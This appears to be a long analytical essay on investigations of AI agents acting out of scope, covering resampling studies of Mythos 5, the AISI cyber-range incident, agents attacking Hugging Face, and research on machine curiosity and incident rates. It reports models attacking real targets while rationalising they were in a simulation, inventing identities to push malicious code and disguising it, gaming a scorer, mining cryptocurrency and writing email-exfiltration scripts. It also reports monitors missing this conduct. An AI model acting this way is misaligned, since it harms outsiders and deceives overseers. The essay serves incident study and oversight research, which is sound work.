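The first two rows are the main evidence against the July explanation of the Mythos 5 incident. The model did notice the signs of a real internet, since the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. If both measurements come from the same reruns, the model acknowledged that the target might be real and acted anyway in at least a third of all reruns, because at most 12% lacked that acknowledgment. In one rerun, it wrote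 that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless".

In the third row, by contrast, a single line ruled out a simulation, and Mythos 5 stopped pursuing the original route entirely, although in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish the package. Whether the target was real therefore affected what the model did. It seems to have needed only a little doubt to continue, and almost any real environment leaves that much. "Recklessness" therefore describes the behaviour better than "mistake", as it would for a person who fires a gun that is probably unloaded.

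The Opus 4.7 results point to a different cause. That model had recognised that the company was real, and further evidence of this changed almost nothing. Permission mattered instead. The model's fault was to assume, without checking, that the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the site from the exercise network and the names matched. It questioned this assumption in only 1.5% of reruns. Belief in a simulation therefore doesn't explain Opus 4.7's behaviour, although July's broader claim, that the model took a real system for part of the exercise, was roughly right.

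The simulation belief seems to have mattered most for the research model. It spent about 50,000 tokens investigating whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a replica. Later it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped. The model backed off in only 5.5% of Anthropic's reruns, which suggests that this outcome was lucky.

The reruns could not settle how lucky this was. If the model had a fresh 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If the same reasoning kept it going each time, it might never stop. Anthropic is unsure which is closer to the truth.

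The 100% result for this model shows only that it would have stopped if it had decided that the company was real. The investigators wrote that conclusion into the model's reasoning, so the result does not show that the model was ready to reach it from the evidence, which is the step where it usually went wrong.

### Momentum and the lack of an exit

Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5 continued partly because it had already started. To test this, researchers inserted a reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope, then varied how many steps the model took before they measured its behaviour. It stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% after one intervening step, 45% after two and 40% after three, compared with 0% without a reminder. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the other two incidents.

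Anthropic found an even stronger effect when it examined the AISI incident. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which the company published on 23 October, describes how Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 runs. Anthropic studied most closely the run in which the model invented people to pressure a software maintainer. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), when Anthropic edited the model's notes to warn it, before the attack began, that it might harm real people, the share of reruns in which it attacked fell from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped in only 2% of reruns, or 5% when the researchers added explicit proof that the developers were real.

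Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports that in AISI's own tests, telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real person outside the evaluation did not lower the attack rate at all. That seems to conflict with the fall from 83% to 13%. The timing and wording of the warnings may explain the difference, since Anthropic put its most effective one into the model's own notes before the attack started. Even so, one successful intervention cannot establish that a model would have stopped if it had known its target was real.

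The models' inability to quit also contributed. In the January incident, the early Opus 4.6 tried to abort the task as soon as it realised its target was unreachable. The command failed, and the model tried seven more times over the rest of the run. Anthropic therefore gave the research model a working way to end its task if the environment had failed, and promised that it would not be penalised for doing so. The model quit within four steps in every rerun that started from the point where it found its target gone, but within ten steps in only 40% of those that started from the later point where it had debated whether the internet was real.

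This change to a test is easy to make and, at least early in a run, effective. It also makes the research model's conduct look more like an inability to accept an unfinished task than a determination to break into things. When the researchers showed the model only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it left the real targets alone in every rerun, but then always started looking for simulated ones.

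All these rates come from runs that started partway through an episode, with the model's earlier steps, some of them harmful, already in the transcript. A model may continue in the same direction simply because of those steps. The edited evidence and simulated replies may also have looked artificial. Anthropic trusts differences between conditions more than any single rate, which is sensible because a grader that is slightly too strict or lenient affects both sides of a comparison.

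### What the model believed

Resampling shows what changes a model's actions. Anthropic used other tests to find out what Mythos 5 took to be true. The first tested whether it could recognise evidence that the system was real. The researchers showed each result the model had received during the incident, without the surrounding text, to a fresh copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled about 1% that way, treated 72% as part of the simulation, and ignored the question for the rest.

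The research model showed a smaller gap, at 66% against 31% during the period when it was debating the question. Neither gap proves dishonesty, because the full transcript included a prompt saying there was no internet access, which is a legitimate reason to interpret ambiguous evidence differently. But Mythos 5's answers changed during the run even though the prompt stayed the same.

The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it decided to publish the package, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers. The figure fell to around 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package at about action 1,400. Later, the program condensed the earlier text to make room, and the figure rose to about 40%. Nothing in the outside world had changed at that moment, which suggests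 that the model's own accumulated text had been making it less likely to acknowledge the possibility, though Anthropic reports the rise without explaining it.

Mythos 5's answers also depended on how the question was worded. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that no operator would read. When it admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or reduced its activity in only 7%. In one exchange, it gave a 5% chance that the target was real. When asked why it was proceeding despite that chance, it called the figure a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%.

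Opus 4.7 conceded much more readily. It initially said it was authorised in 75% of answers, but when the researchers asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's system, it conceded every time that it was not authorised. The research model admitted at least some bias in every answer. These concessions are weaker evidence than they look because, as Breunig said about customers' complaints, models tend to agree with a person who challenges them. Mythos 5's refusal to concede is stronger evidence because it went against that tendency.

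### Reasoning text and internal activity

A chain of thought is evidence because it often contains information that the actions alone do not. Without the reasoning text, nobody would know that Opus 4.7 had noticed the company's users were real. But a chain of thought can leave out what influenced the model. In 2025, a group at Anthropic led by Yanda Chen tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint and selecting the cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of them. Anthropic's September study cites Betley and colleagues (2026) and tests in the Mythos 5 system card on the same limitation.

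In the package incident, the model's claim that "this is a simulation" was also its reason for continuing. An assessor should therefore give that claim less weight than an admission that the target was real, which gave the model a reason to stop. The monitor that missed this incident flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results.

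Even so, Anthropic says it trusts reasoning text and follow-up answers more than resampling or internal measurements, because researchers have the most experience interpreting the first two. This ranking is odd because in July, relying on reasoning text led the company to an explanation it later revised. The study is most persuasive where it compares what a model wrote with what it did when the evidence changed.

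Anthropic also looked at the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. One tool measures how closely these numbers resemble the pattern that usually precedes a given word. In passages where Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated, this tool detected words of doubt such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in similar control passages. Another tool translates the activations into a paragraph of ordinary language. Its output described the environment as real for 44 of the 234 actions in which the model had called it simulated.

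These findings are suggestive at best. The difference between 11.6% and 8.2% is small, and the translation tool can produce false details. The tool's output also described some of the model's answers as "building a justification for continuing", but the model was then writing an argument for continuing, so the description may just summarise the text. Anthropic calls the results inconclusive on their own. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, which leaves open how sincere the model's mistaken belief was.

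### Looking for causes in training

Rerunning the same transcript with a different model shows how much of the behaviour comes from the model and how much from the situation. At action 67, Mythos 5 declined to proceed in about 23% of reruns, its successor Mythos 5.1 in about 85%, and Claude Opus 5 in all of them. Kumari reports a similar contrast for the AISI incident, where 83% of reruns with Mythos 5 led to an attack, compared with between 0 and 13% for three other models. But the ranking does not always hold. Opus 5 also almost always proceeded at the point where the research model began engaging other parties' systems.

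If models differ this much in the same situation, the cause is probably how their developers trained them. But Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the newer models' conduct, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Anthropic searched its training records for the origin of the biased reasoning. It focused on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a good score. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour by saying that it was in a simulation. In one, it decided to use a colleague's credit card without clear authorisation, reasoning that the environment was a sandbox. Many of these episodes involved faulty tasks with no legitimate solution.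 The model was also right that the websites were simulated, so training may have taught it to assume a simulation whenever it was unsure.

This origin is plausible but not established. The excuse became less common as Mythos 5's training went on, which would be unexpected if the training had rewarded it. On the tasks where the excuse was most frequent, late-stage Opus 5 used it somewhat more often than late-stage Mythos 5 (0.21% against 0.14%), yet Opus 5 behaved better in most of the later tests. Several older models also scored worse than Mythos 5 on a separate test of biased reasoning that Anthropic built. Anthropic concluded that it had found no single root cause.

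Anthropic did find a decision that it now calls a mistake, which was to remove deliberately impossible tasks from Mythos 5's training. These tasks rewarded the model only for accepting failure. The company had trained one version with them and one without. Some weak evidence suggested that the tasks made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable, so Anthropic released that one. In a later experiment, it took a copy of the model from midway through training and continued training it with a wider range of such tasks. The resulting model had an average biased-reasoning score of about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

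That experiment is stronger evidence than a search of old records because it changed the training and measured the result. But it shows only that the extra training reduces the behaviour, not what originally caused it. Adding a prohibition to a prompt has the same limitation.

In another experiment, Anthropic deliberately created the suspected cause by training a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 on flawed tasks that encouraged reward hacking, which means earning a good score in a way the designers did not intend. Researchers then put the variant in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. It carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight of Anthropic's production models never did. This shows that rewarding cheating can produce such an attack, but whether it did at OpenAI depends on how OpenAI trained its models.

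Training can also lead agents to cross boundaries before it is finished. In December 2025, researchers working on ROME, an agent from Alibaba, reported that it had begun unauthorised activity, including cryptocurrency mining, according to Hindustan Times. The mining diverted computing power meant for training. The developers said they had not asked for it in any task and described it as a side effect of reinforcement learning. An assessor therefore knows when the behaviour appeared, but it remains unclear what the training was rewarding, because mining does not obviously help an agent complete its tasks. Rerunning versions of the model saved before and after the behaviour appeared would help narrow this down.

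On 18 November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent wrote them after a reset of its context, the text a model has available to work from. It never ran them and sent no email. OpenAI said it was uncertain of the cause, but that the behaviour "might be rooted in interventions involved in training models to resist prompt injections". One guess is that such training exposes a model to many examples of planted instructions to steal email, and a model that has lost track of its task reproduces one. If so, a version trained without the intervention should write such scripts less often after the same kind of reset.

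METR has proposed making tests like this part of serious investigations. According to The Decoder, its plan would let independent researchers run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. In the most thorough investigations, researchers would also run ablations, removing part of the training data, training a model on the rest and checking whether the behaviour disappears. This would test a suspected cause more directly than searching records. But each comparison requires training another version of the model, and the behaviour may have several causes, any one of which could produce it without the others. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Its initial agreement with Anthropic to examine the four incidents runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend.

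## Deciding whether an agent acted out of curiosity

People often call an agent curious when it looks through systems its task gave it no reason to open. The word implies a cause, and the remedy depends on the cause. If an agent explores because it is stuck on its task, giving it a way to quit may stop the exploring, as it did in many reruns with Anthropic's research model. But an agent exploring to find things out would have no particular reason to stop when given a way to quit.

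### Curiosity in people and in machines

Psychologists who write about curiosity mostly mean intrinsic curiosity, as when someone skips to the last page of a detective novel just to find out who did it.

Daniel Berlyne, working in the 1950s and 1960s, thought that new, complex, surprising or puzzling things raise arousal in animals and people, and that exploring relieves it. He distinguished investigating one puzzling thing from looking around for stimulation of any sort, as a bored person does. In 1994 George Loewenstein proposed that curiosity comes from an information gap, the difference between what people know and what they want to know. On his account, people have to know something about a subject before they can notice a gap, so a reader one chapter from the end of a book should be more curious than one who has only seen the cover.

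Jürgen Schmidhuber brought the idea of curiosity into machine learning in 1991. Reinforcement learning works badly when the agent almost never reaches a reward by chance, as when the only reward is at the far end of a maze. Schmidhuber's solution was to also reward the agent for learning about its surroundings. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) presents a well-known version that rewards the agent for encountering outcomes it failed to predict.

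Their agent plays a video game from the screen. One neural network turns each screen into a list of numbers, called features. Another takes the current features and the agent's chosen action and predicts the features of the next screen. The agent acts, the next screen appears, and the program computes a bonus from the size of the error:

bonus = (η/2) × ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

The double bars with the square mean that the program squares the difference for each feature and adds up the results. The factor η (eta) sets how large the bonuses are overall.

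Suppose there are three features (the real system used 288) and η is 1. The agent walks through a doorway. The network predicted 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 for the next screen, and the actual features are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The differences are 0.4, 0 and 0.3, their squares add up to 0.25, and the bonus is half of that, 0.125. The network then learns from its error. The next time the agent uses that doorway, the network predicts 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, so the squared error is 0.02 and the bonus is 0.01. The agent can now get a larger bonus from a doorway it hasn't tried.

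A bonus for surprise has a flaw, which Schmidhuber illustrated with a television showing white noise. Nobody can predict the next pattern of dots, so the agent could watch the screen and collect bonuses forever. Pathak and colleagues dealt with this by training the first network to work out which action the agent had taken from what it saw before and after. Random dots don't help with that task, so training does not push the network to represent them. When the researchers filled 40% of the agent's view with noise, it still solved its maze every time, while a version that predicted raw pixels did much worse. This method does not solve the problem when the agent can cause the noise. In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues gave similar agents in a maze a television whose channel they could change, and the agents learned to find their way through far more slowly.

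An agent trained on the curiosity bonus alone got through more than 30% of the first level of Super Mario Bros. It also learned to dodge and kill enemies, perhaps because dying early meant seeing only familiar screens. But on the third level, an agent already trained on the first reached a point it could not pass. It saw nothing new there, so its bonus fell almost to zero, and further training on the bonus alone cut the average distance it covered by more than two thirds. Pathak and colleagues call this "vaguely analogous to boredom".

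### Exploring without a curiosity bonus

A language model can explore without such a bonus. It first learns to predict text, much of it written by people who investigate things, and then trains on tasks. A coding agent will usually do better if it reads the surrounding files before changing one, so training for success indirectly rewards looking around. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) also distinguishes agents with a built-in signal, such as prediction error, from capable agents that choose what to do without one.

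Nothing published about the Hugging Face agents mentions a curiosity bonus. Outsiders can't rule one out, because OpenAI removed some details of the research model's training from the outside report, but the agents' behaviour can be explained without one.

An agent can also explore out of habit, so instrumental exploration and intrinsic curiosity are not the only possible explanations. If listing the contents of a folder was nearly always useful in training, a model may do it even when it is useless. That exploration serves no goal, but it is not a search for knowledge either.

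*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) sets a stricter condition. An agent can try many different actions without changing how it predicts the world. The paper calls this interaction-level exploration and argues that it is necessary for curiosity but not sufficient, since curiosity in the traditional sense also changes the predictions. A language model's weights normally stay fixed during a run, but the paper allows the predictions to be stored elsewhere, such as in written hypotheses that the agent revises or in a memory it keeps. A deployed agent could therefore meet the condition by keeping and correcting notes, but not by exploring without using what it finds.

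### Three tests

If intrinsic curiosity means seeking information that serves no other goal, it should leave evidence that an assessor can look for. The most direct test is to make the information useless for the task, make sure the agent knows this, and check whether it still looks. The agent must know because it may otherwise search hard for something useless that it thinks it needs.

One test of curiosity is whether the agent keeps looking when doing so uses up its budget, delays its work or puts the task at risk. This alone proves little, since an agent could accept those drawbacks to get useful information. The test becomes informative when the agent knows that the information is useless.

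A novelty test checks whether an agent looks more often in places it knows less about. This helps distinguish curiosity from habit, because an agent acting out of habit should open a folder about as often whether or not it already knows what is inside.

An experiment could combine all three tests. An agent has to repair a program in one folder, and the prompt truthfully describes a second folder as irrelevant to the repair. In half of the runs, the agent has already read a full summary of the second folder. Suppose it opens that folder in 60 of 100 runs without the summary and in 58 of 100 with it. The exploring passes the usefulness test, but it hardly depends on what the agent doesn't know, so habit is the better explanation. If the figures were 60 and 10, curiosity would be a plausible explanation. The researchers could then deduct a tenth of the agent's budget for each irrelevant file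 it opens and measure how much of the difference remained.

A model that passes the tests might still have learned from stories how a curious character behaves. The tests can establish that it seeks out information for its own sake, which is what an operator needs to know, but not what the model experiences, if anything, when it does so.

### Why agents joined the Hugging Face attack

Nobody has run an experiment like this on the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but Wijk and colleagues made a rough tally of the motives some of them stated. They took the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, around 8 to 9 a.m. UTC on 11 July, and had a model label each agent's stated motives, with several labels allowed per agent.

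| Reason the model found | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other runs, from a private dataset | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The label for opportunistic exploration, given to 44 agents, is weak evidence of curiosity because it overlaps with the label for interest in the scorer. Only three agents lacked the latter, so at least 41 of the 44 had both. "Opportunistic" also suggests looking around in case something useful is there, which would be instrumental exploration.

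The model also picked a primary motive for each agent. For about 60% of agents, this was understanding the scorer or getting its source code, and for roughly 30% it was finding solutions or other agents' runs. That leaves about 10% for the other motives in the table, so exploration could have been the primary motive of at most about ten agents.

These numbers are uncertain. The investigators say they had no time to inspect the labels carefully, and that the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart. The labels are also based only on what the agents wrote, which may not be why they acted. But a few wrong labels would not change the overall result. Curiosity could have been the usual motive only if the model had mislabeled most of the 100 agents in the same direction.

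The agents' conduct fits the tally fairly well but never provides a clean test of it. On usefulness, the agents' interest in Hugging Face fell after they found nothing there that helped them fool the scorer, but many runs ended suddenly at about the same time, on 12 July, which could explain much of the fall. The large-budget coordinator that had taken over PHASEONE10841's work is slightly better evidence. It hoped that Hugging Face's machines might be connected to the programs the agents had to attack, and it seemed to lose interest once other agents found no connection. But its transcript stops soon afterwards, so it may simply have run out of budget.

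Some agents gave up a lot for information, and a few agreed to end their runs early so that others could learn how the scorer worked. They wrote about the benefit to their "peers", which suggests they wanted the information because it was useful, though a person who did the same might seem to have a passion for knowledge. At least one agent weighed the likely benefit against the risk. It had found a way to make the scorer reveal information about itself after an agent submitted its answer. Shortly before its own submission, it estimated that the experiment could help in fewer than 5% of cases and might carry a 20% risk of spoiling its task. It removed the mechanism and submitted without learning what the experiment would have shown.

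About 20% of the agents on the message board were involved in the attack before one of them showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server. The share then rose quickly to over 90%. The private data was no more novel than it had been the day before, but the agents now had a better chance of getting it. This fits agents looking for something useful, but curious agents also need access before they can explore, so the increase doesn't show whether they acted out of curiosity.

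The agents' study of crashes comes closest to what a scientist would recognise as inquiry. Their working environments sometimes reset without warning, and agents discussed why on the board. An early explanation was memory errors, but it lost support when other agents reported resets while using little memory. An agent then built an automatic log to distinguish between the remaining explanations. The agents' shared understanding changed as evidence came in, which would arguably meet the standard in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*. Yet they also had a practical reason to investigate, because they hoped a reset would load the easier target programs they had prepared, so their learning doesn't establish that they acted out of curiosity.

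Two pieces of evidence for curiosity are better. The first is that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them. Wijk and colleagues describe agents broadly hoping to find something interesting to share with the board. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers reasoned that logs of earlier attempts might contain something new even if every attempt had failed, and that it had plenty of budget left. This reasoning is vaguer than a plan, but what the agent hoped to find would still have served the group's project.

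The other is a single remark, the clearest statement of intrinsic interest in the report. An agent considering work that would not help with its own task gave "intellectual value" as a reason for doing it. The wording is the investigators' paraphrase, and they could not make out the beginning of the passage. The agent was talking about building something for other agents to use, not about joining the attack, and in the same sentence it also gave a practical reason, that the work might help a peer.

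Rerunning the agents with useless information within reach would tell us more about whether they acted out of curiosity than rereading the records of what they did. This isn't possible for now with most of the attacking agents, because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the research model they ran on, and even its own researchers can't access it.

### What models do without a task

Another way to look for curiosity is to give the agent no task. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each. Each run lasted ten cycles, and after each cycle the program restarted the model with its full history and a note it had written to itself. The models could save and search memories and send messages to a human operator, who wrote only in reply. They could not run code or act on anything outside the experiment.

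In seven of the 18 runs, the model gave itself a project. One o3 agent recalled what it knew about how ants find routes, invented an algorithm with a "negative pheromone" that marks paths to avoid, wrote a simulation it could not run, and then checked its code for mistakes. In four runs, the model experimented on itself. For example, a Gemini agent predicted its first action in the next cycle, got it wrong, and changed the experiment to predict only the general type of action. In the other seven runs, the model wrote philosophy about its own nature. All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 were projects, all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 were philosophy, and Grok 4 had one run of each kind.

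By the standard used for persona files, this exploring was prompted, so it doesn't show what models do when nobody wants anything from them. The system prompt introduced the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator replied that the point was to see what emerges when an agent can investigate whatever interests it. The prompt doesn't explain why the models chose such different subjects. Szeider thinks their training explains the patterns, and describes his labels as categories of behaviour, not mental states.

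No agent in the study asked for more capabilities or tried to continue beyond its session. This is mildly reassuring, but the agents had no access to files, networks or credentials, so they had almost no boundaries to cross. They might behave differently in longer runs with real access.

*Read and Ignore* (2026) placed ten models in public service scenarios that came with files, mostly without telling them what to do. In these open-ended runs, the agents read records beyond the introductory files 96.9% of the time, but produced a document or took up a task of their own only 18.7% of the time. Most of the runs (80.3%) were idle. When asked for a specific piece of work, agents produced something in 86.0% of runs but read the relevant files in only 50.0%. Some wrote the summary they had been asked for without reading what they were summarising.

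The 96.9% reading rate may not reflect curiosity, even though the agents had no task that reading could help. In 32.4% of the open-ended runs the agent stated that it needed an instruction, compared with 1.2% in an empty sandbox with no scenario, so many of the agents may have been reading to find out what somebody wanted from them. Reading also took little effort. The 50.0% rate also suggests something other than curiosity, because a strong appetite for information should persist when the agent has a task, especially one that requires the information.

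Another prompt in the study named the files but left the task open. The nine models tested with it behaved almost as before, reading a file in 90% of runs and producing something in 19%. The scenarios included "decision levers", which were opportunities for an agent to influence a decision. Agents mentioned at least one in 59% of these runs and worked on one in 3.1%. The 3.1% figure is more relevant to concerns about agents going out of scope. These agents usually read files but rarely acted on the levers, whereas the agents at Hugging Face had a goal, found a route to it blocked and encouraged one another.

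How much an agent does unasked also depends on the program around it. *OpenLife* (2026) describes six agents that ran for a long period on the chat service Discord. It counted a message as spontaneous if nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes, a loose criterion that would also count messages the program had prompted the agent to write. Spontaneous messages were rare at first, which the paper attributes partly to inadequate support for sustained, self-directed work. They came to dominate after the design was changed. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) goes further and makes setting its own task a fixed step in the agent's loop. An agent built this way will always appear to have interests, because the program will not continue until the agent names a task.

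### Exploration in games

Games make exploration easier to measure because the researcher knows what there is to find. In 2024, Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a standard problem in which a player chooses repeatedly between options with unknown chances of giving a reward. A good player tries each option often enough to learn which is best and then mostly sticks with it. Only GPT-4 explored well enough, and only when it was prompted to reason step by step and given a summary of its past results. In the other setups, the models often abandoned the best option after early bad luck and never returned to it.

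In 2025 Lan Pan, Hanbo Xie and Robert Wilson compared AI models with people on Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine elements, such as water and fire, to discover new ones. Most models discovered fewer elements than people did, though OpenAI's o1 discovered more. The weaker models chose mainly by how uncertain a combination was, while people also considered whether a new element was likely to open up further combinations.

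The object of the game is to discover elements, so choosing by uncertainty is simply how to play it and does not show that a model passes the novelty test. The result does not show whether a model would explore if discoveries went unrewarded. Both studies also used models that are now old, and o1's result suggests that newer models will not score as low. The studies are useful mainly for showing that skill at exploring is separate from a wish to explore, since a model may explore a lot but badly, or be very good at it and explore only on request.

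A task that lets players set their own goals gives more direct evidence of motive. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports in its title that models and people choose goals differently in such a task. This is another reason not to infer a model's motive from what a person would have wanted in its place.

### Chimpanzees and holiday photographs

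The best-known story of a curious agent dates from October 2024, when Anthropic first let Claude operate a computer by looking at the screen and moving the cursor. Anthropic said that while its staff were filming a coding demonstration, Claude stopped and began looking through photographs of Yellowstone. The company presented this as an amusing slip, along with another in which Claude accidentally stopped a screen recording and lost the footage.

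The photographs were no use for the coding task, so the episode appears to pass the usefulness test. No stronger conclusion is possible, because there is no public transcript and Anthropic has not reported a rerun. An accidental click on a link or a picture would have looked the same in the recording. The episode is now an anecdote about an early system, and people remember it because a bored office worker might do the same thing.

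In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute warn against building a science on stories like this. They compare research into whether AI systems scheme to the attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes, which they say attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdote and description, and lacked a strong theory. Herbert Terrace, who ran one of those projects, changed his mind after reviewing film of his chimpanzee, Nim, and finding that many of Nim's signs repeated what his teachers had just signed. The Gemini agent was in a similar position to Nim, since its operator had told it to investigate whatever interested it.

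Their paper came out a year before the Hugging Face intrusion, and the complaint about anecdotes is weaker now that investigators have studied whole incidents and rerun parts of some. The warning about human traits still applies, even when a model does the attributing. Szeider asked each of his six models to rate all 18 histories on a ten-point scale from no experience at all to a full human-like inner life. The same history could score anywhere from 1 to 9 depending on the model, and the ratings correlated at only 0.23. Experience is harder to judge than motive, so the labels for the Hugging Face agents are probably more reliable than these ratings, but they also came from a single model inferring motives the agents had not stated.

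There is still a good case for describing agents in mental terms. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that it is reasonable to treat a system as having beliefs and aims when doing so predicts its behaviour. A reader told that "the agent wanted to know how the scorer worked" would correctly expect the agent to look for logs and source code. A description of the same conduct in terms of text and probabilities would be longer and would predict less.

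Researchers can also define a word such as "curiosity" as something they can count. Pathak and colleagues use it for a number in a program. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues, 2026) uses "model curiosity" for questions that bring out gaps in knowledge, assumptions or alternatives, and finds that these make up 17–28% of the questions models ask across four sets of conversations. That figure can be checked without knowing what a model feels. Readers can go wrong if they carry the word's meaning from one study into another, because thoughtful questions to a user are not evidence of whether a model would open a stranger's database.

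Summerfield and colleagues' objection is therefore strongest when a mental term is used without a way to measure it, as "curious" is for the agents at Hugging Face. We would expect curious agents to explore a wide range of things that were new to them, and to continue even when exploring could not help them. In the records, the agents mostly search for ways to beat the scorer, which "instrumental exploration" describes better.

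## Measuring how often agents cross boundaries

People who give an agent access to real systems need to know how often it goes out of scope, whatever its motive. A list of incidents is little help because it leaves out the runs in which nothing went wrong. It can also count several runs as one incident. For example, the AI Incident Database counts the ten runs in which agents went out of scope at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) as one incident.

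Measuring a rate requires a defined action, a count of the runs in which an agent could have taken that action, and a description of the conditions. The count is hard to get right. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four serious incidents, or one in 120 million. Its earlier search covered 141,006 runs, all with possible internet access, and found three of those four incidents, or one in 47,000. Most of the extra transcripts came from agents that probably could not have broken into anyone's systems, so including them makes incidents look much rarer.

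### 122 runs at the AI Security Institute

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) contains the figures needed to calculate a rate, because AISI reviewed every run, not just the one that caused alarm. AISI had been using seven models to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Each agent had to break in and retrieve protected data. AISI had left the internet open so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks that agents could attack and named several systems that they could not, but it did not explain what they could use the internet for.

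On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. The data came from the run in which Mythos 5 used invented people to pressure a software maintainer to accept malicious code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and found no resulting harm, though it acknowledged that in several cases only a person's vigilance had prevented harm.

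Ten of the 122 runs included at least one unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, which is 8.2%. Another 122 runs would probably have given a somewhat different figure, so the rate needs an interval. The Wilson interval works well for small samples and rare events. For a proportion p in n runs, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.082 and n = 122, the interval runs from about 4.5% to 14.4%. If the runs are independent, intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time.

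AISI's runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub that offered to collaborate and explained how to reuse accounts it had created. Later agents found and used what it had left. Misconduct in one run could therefore make misconduct in another more likely, so the interval is too narrow.

Actions would be an even worse unit than runs. An agent that invents an identity, sends a message under that identity and then sends a file has taken three actions after going out of scope once. Dividing 19 actions by 122 runs gives 15.6%, but this figure isn't a proportion and could have exceeded 100% if a few agents had taken many more actions.

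Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. We can't rank the models by these totals without knowing how many runs each had. Both of Sol's actions came from the same run, so if Sol had run only four times, it would have taken such actions in 25% of its runs. AISI gives the number of runs for both models, which leaves 44 runs for the other five models.

| Model | Runs | Runs out of scope | Rate | 95% interval |
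|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4–35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5–14.5% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8.0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5–14.4% |

If Mythos 5 and Sol had the same true rate and the runs were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. This is fair evidence that the models differ, but it is weakened because agents shared accounts and because some runs had faulty prompts, which may have affected one model more than the other. The other five models averaged fewer than nine runs each. A model that goes out of scope 8% of the time would get through nine runs without doing so nearly half the time, so the lack of out-of-scope runs among these models is little evidence that their rates are low. The overall figure also depends on the mix of models. Without Mythos 5, it would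 have been one run in 79, or 1.3%.

None of these rates applies to ordinary use. Customers get models with the filters on, and few give an agent a nearly impossible hacking task. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going out of scope. These conditions probably raised the rate. But AISI counted only actions against real outsiders, which leaves out milder boundary crossings. A week before it discovered the incident, AISI had reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

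AISI turned off internet access in a later range test, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. This is safer, but such tests can no longer measure how often agents attack outsiders.

### A simulation based on the incident

In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's successor to Sol for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker reaches a target by corrupting software that the target uses. They ran the tests in Petri, an open-source tool in which one model, the auditor, plays the user and makes up the result of every command while the tested model works on the task. Nothing the tested model did reached a real network, so the tests exposed no one to an attack.

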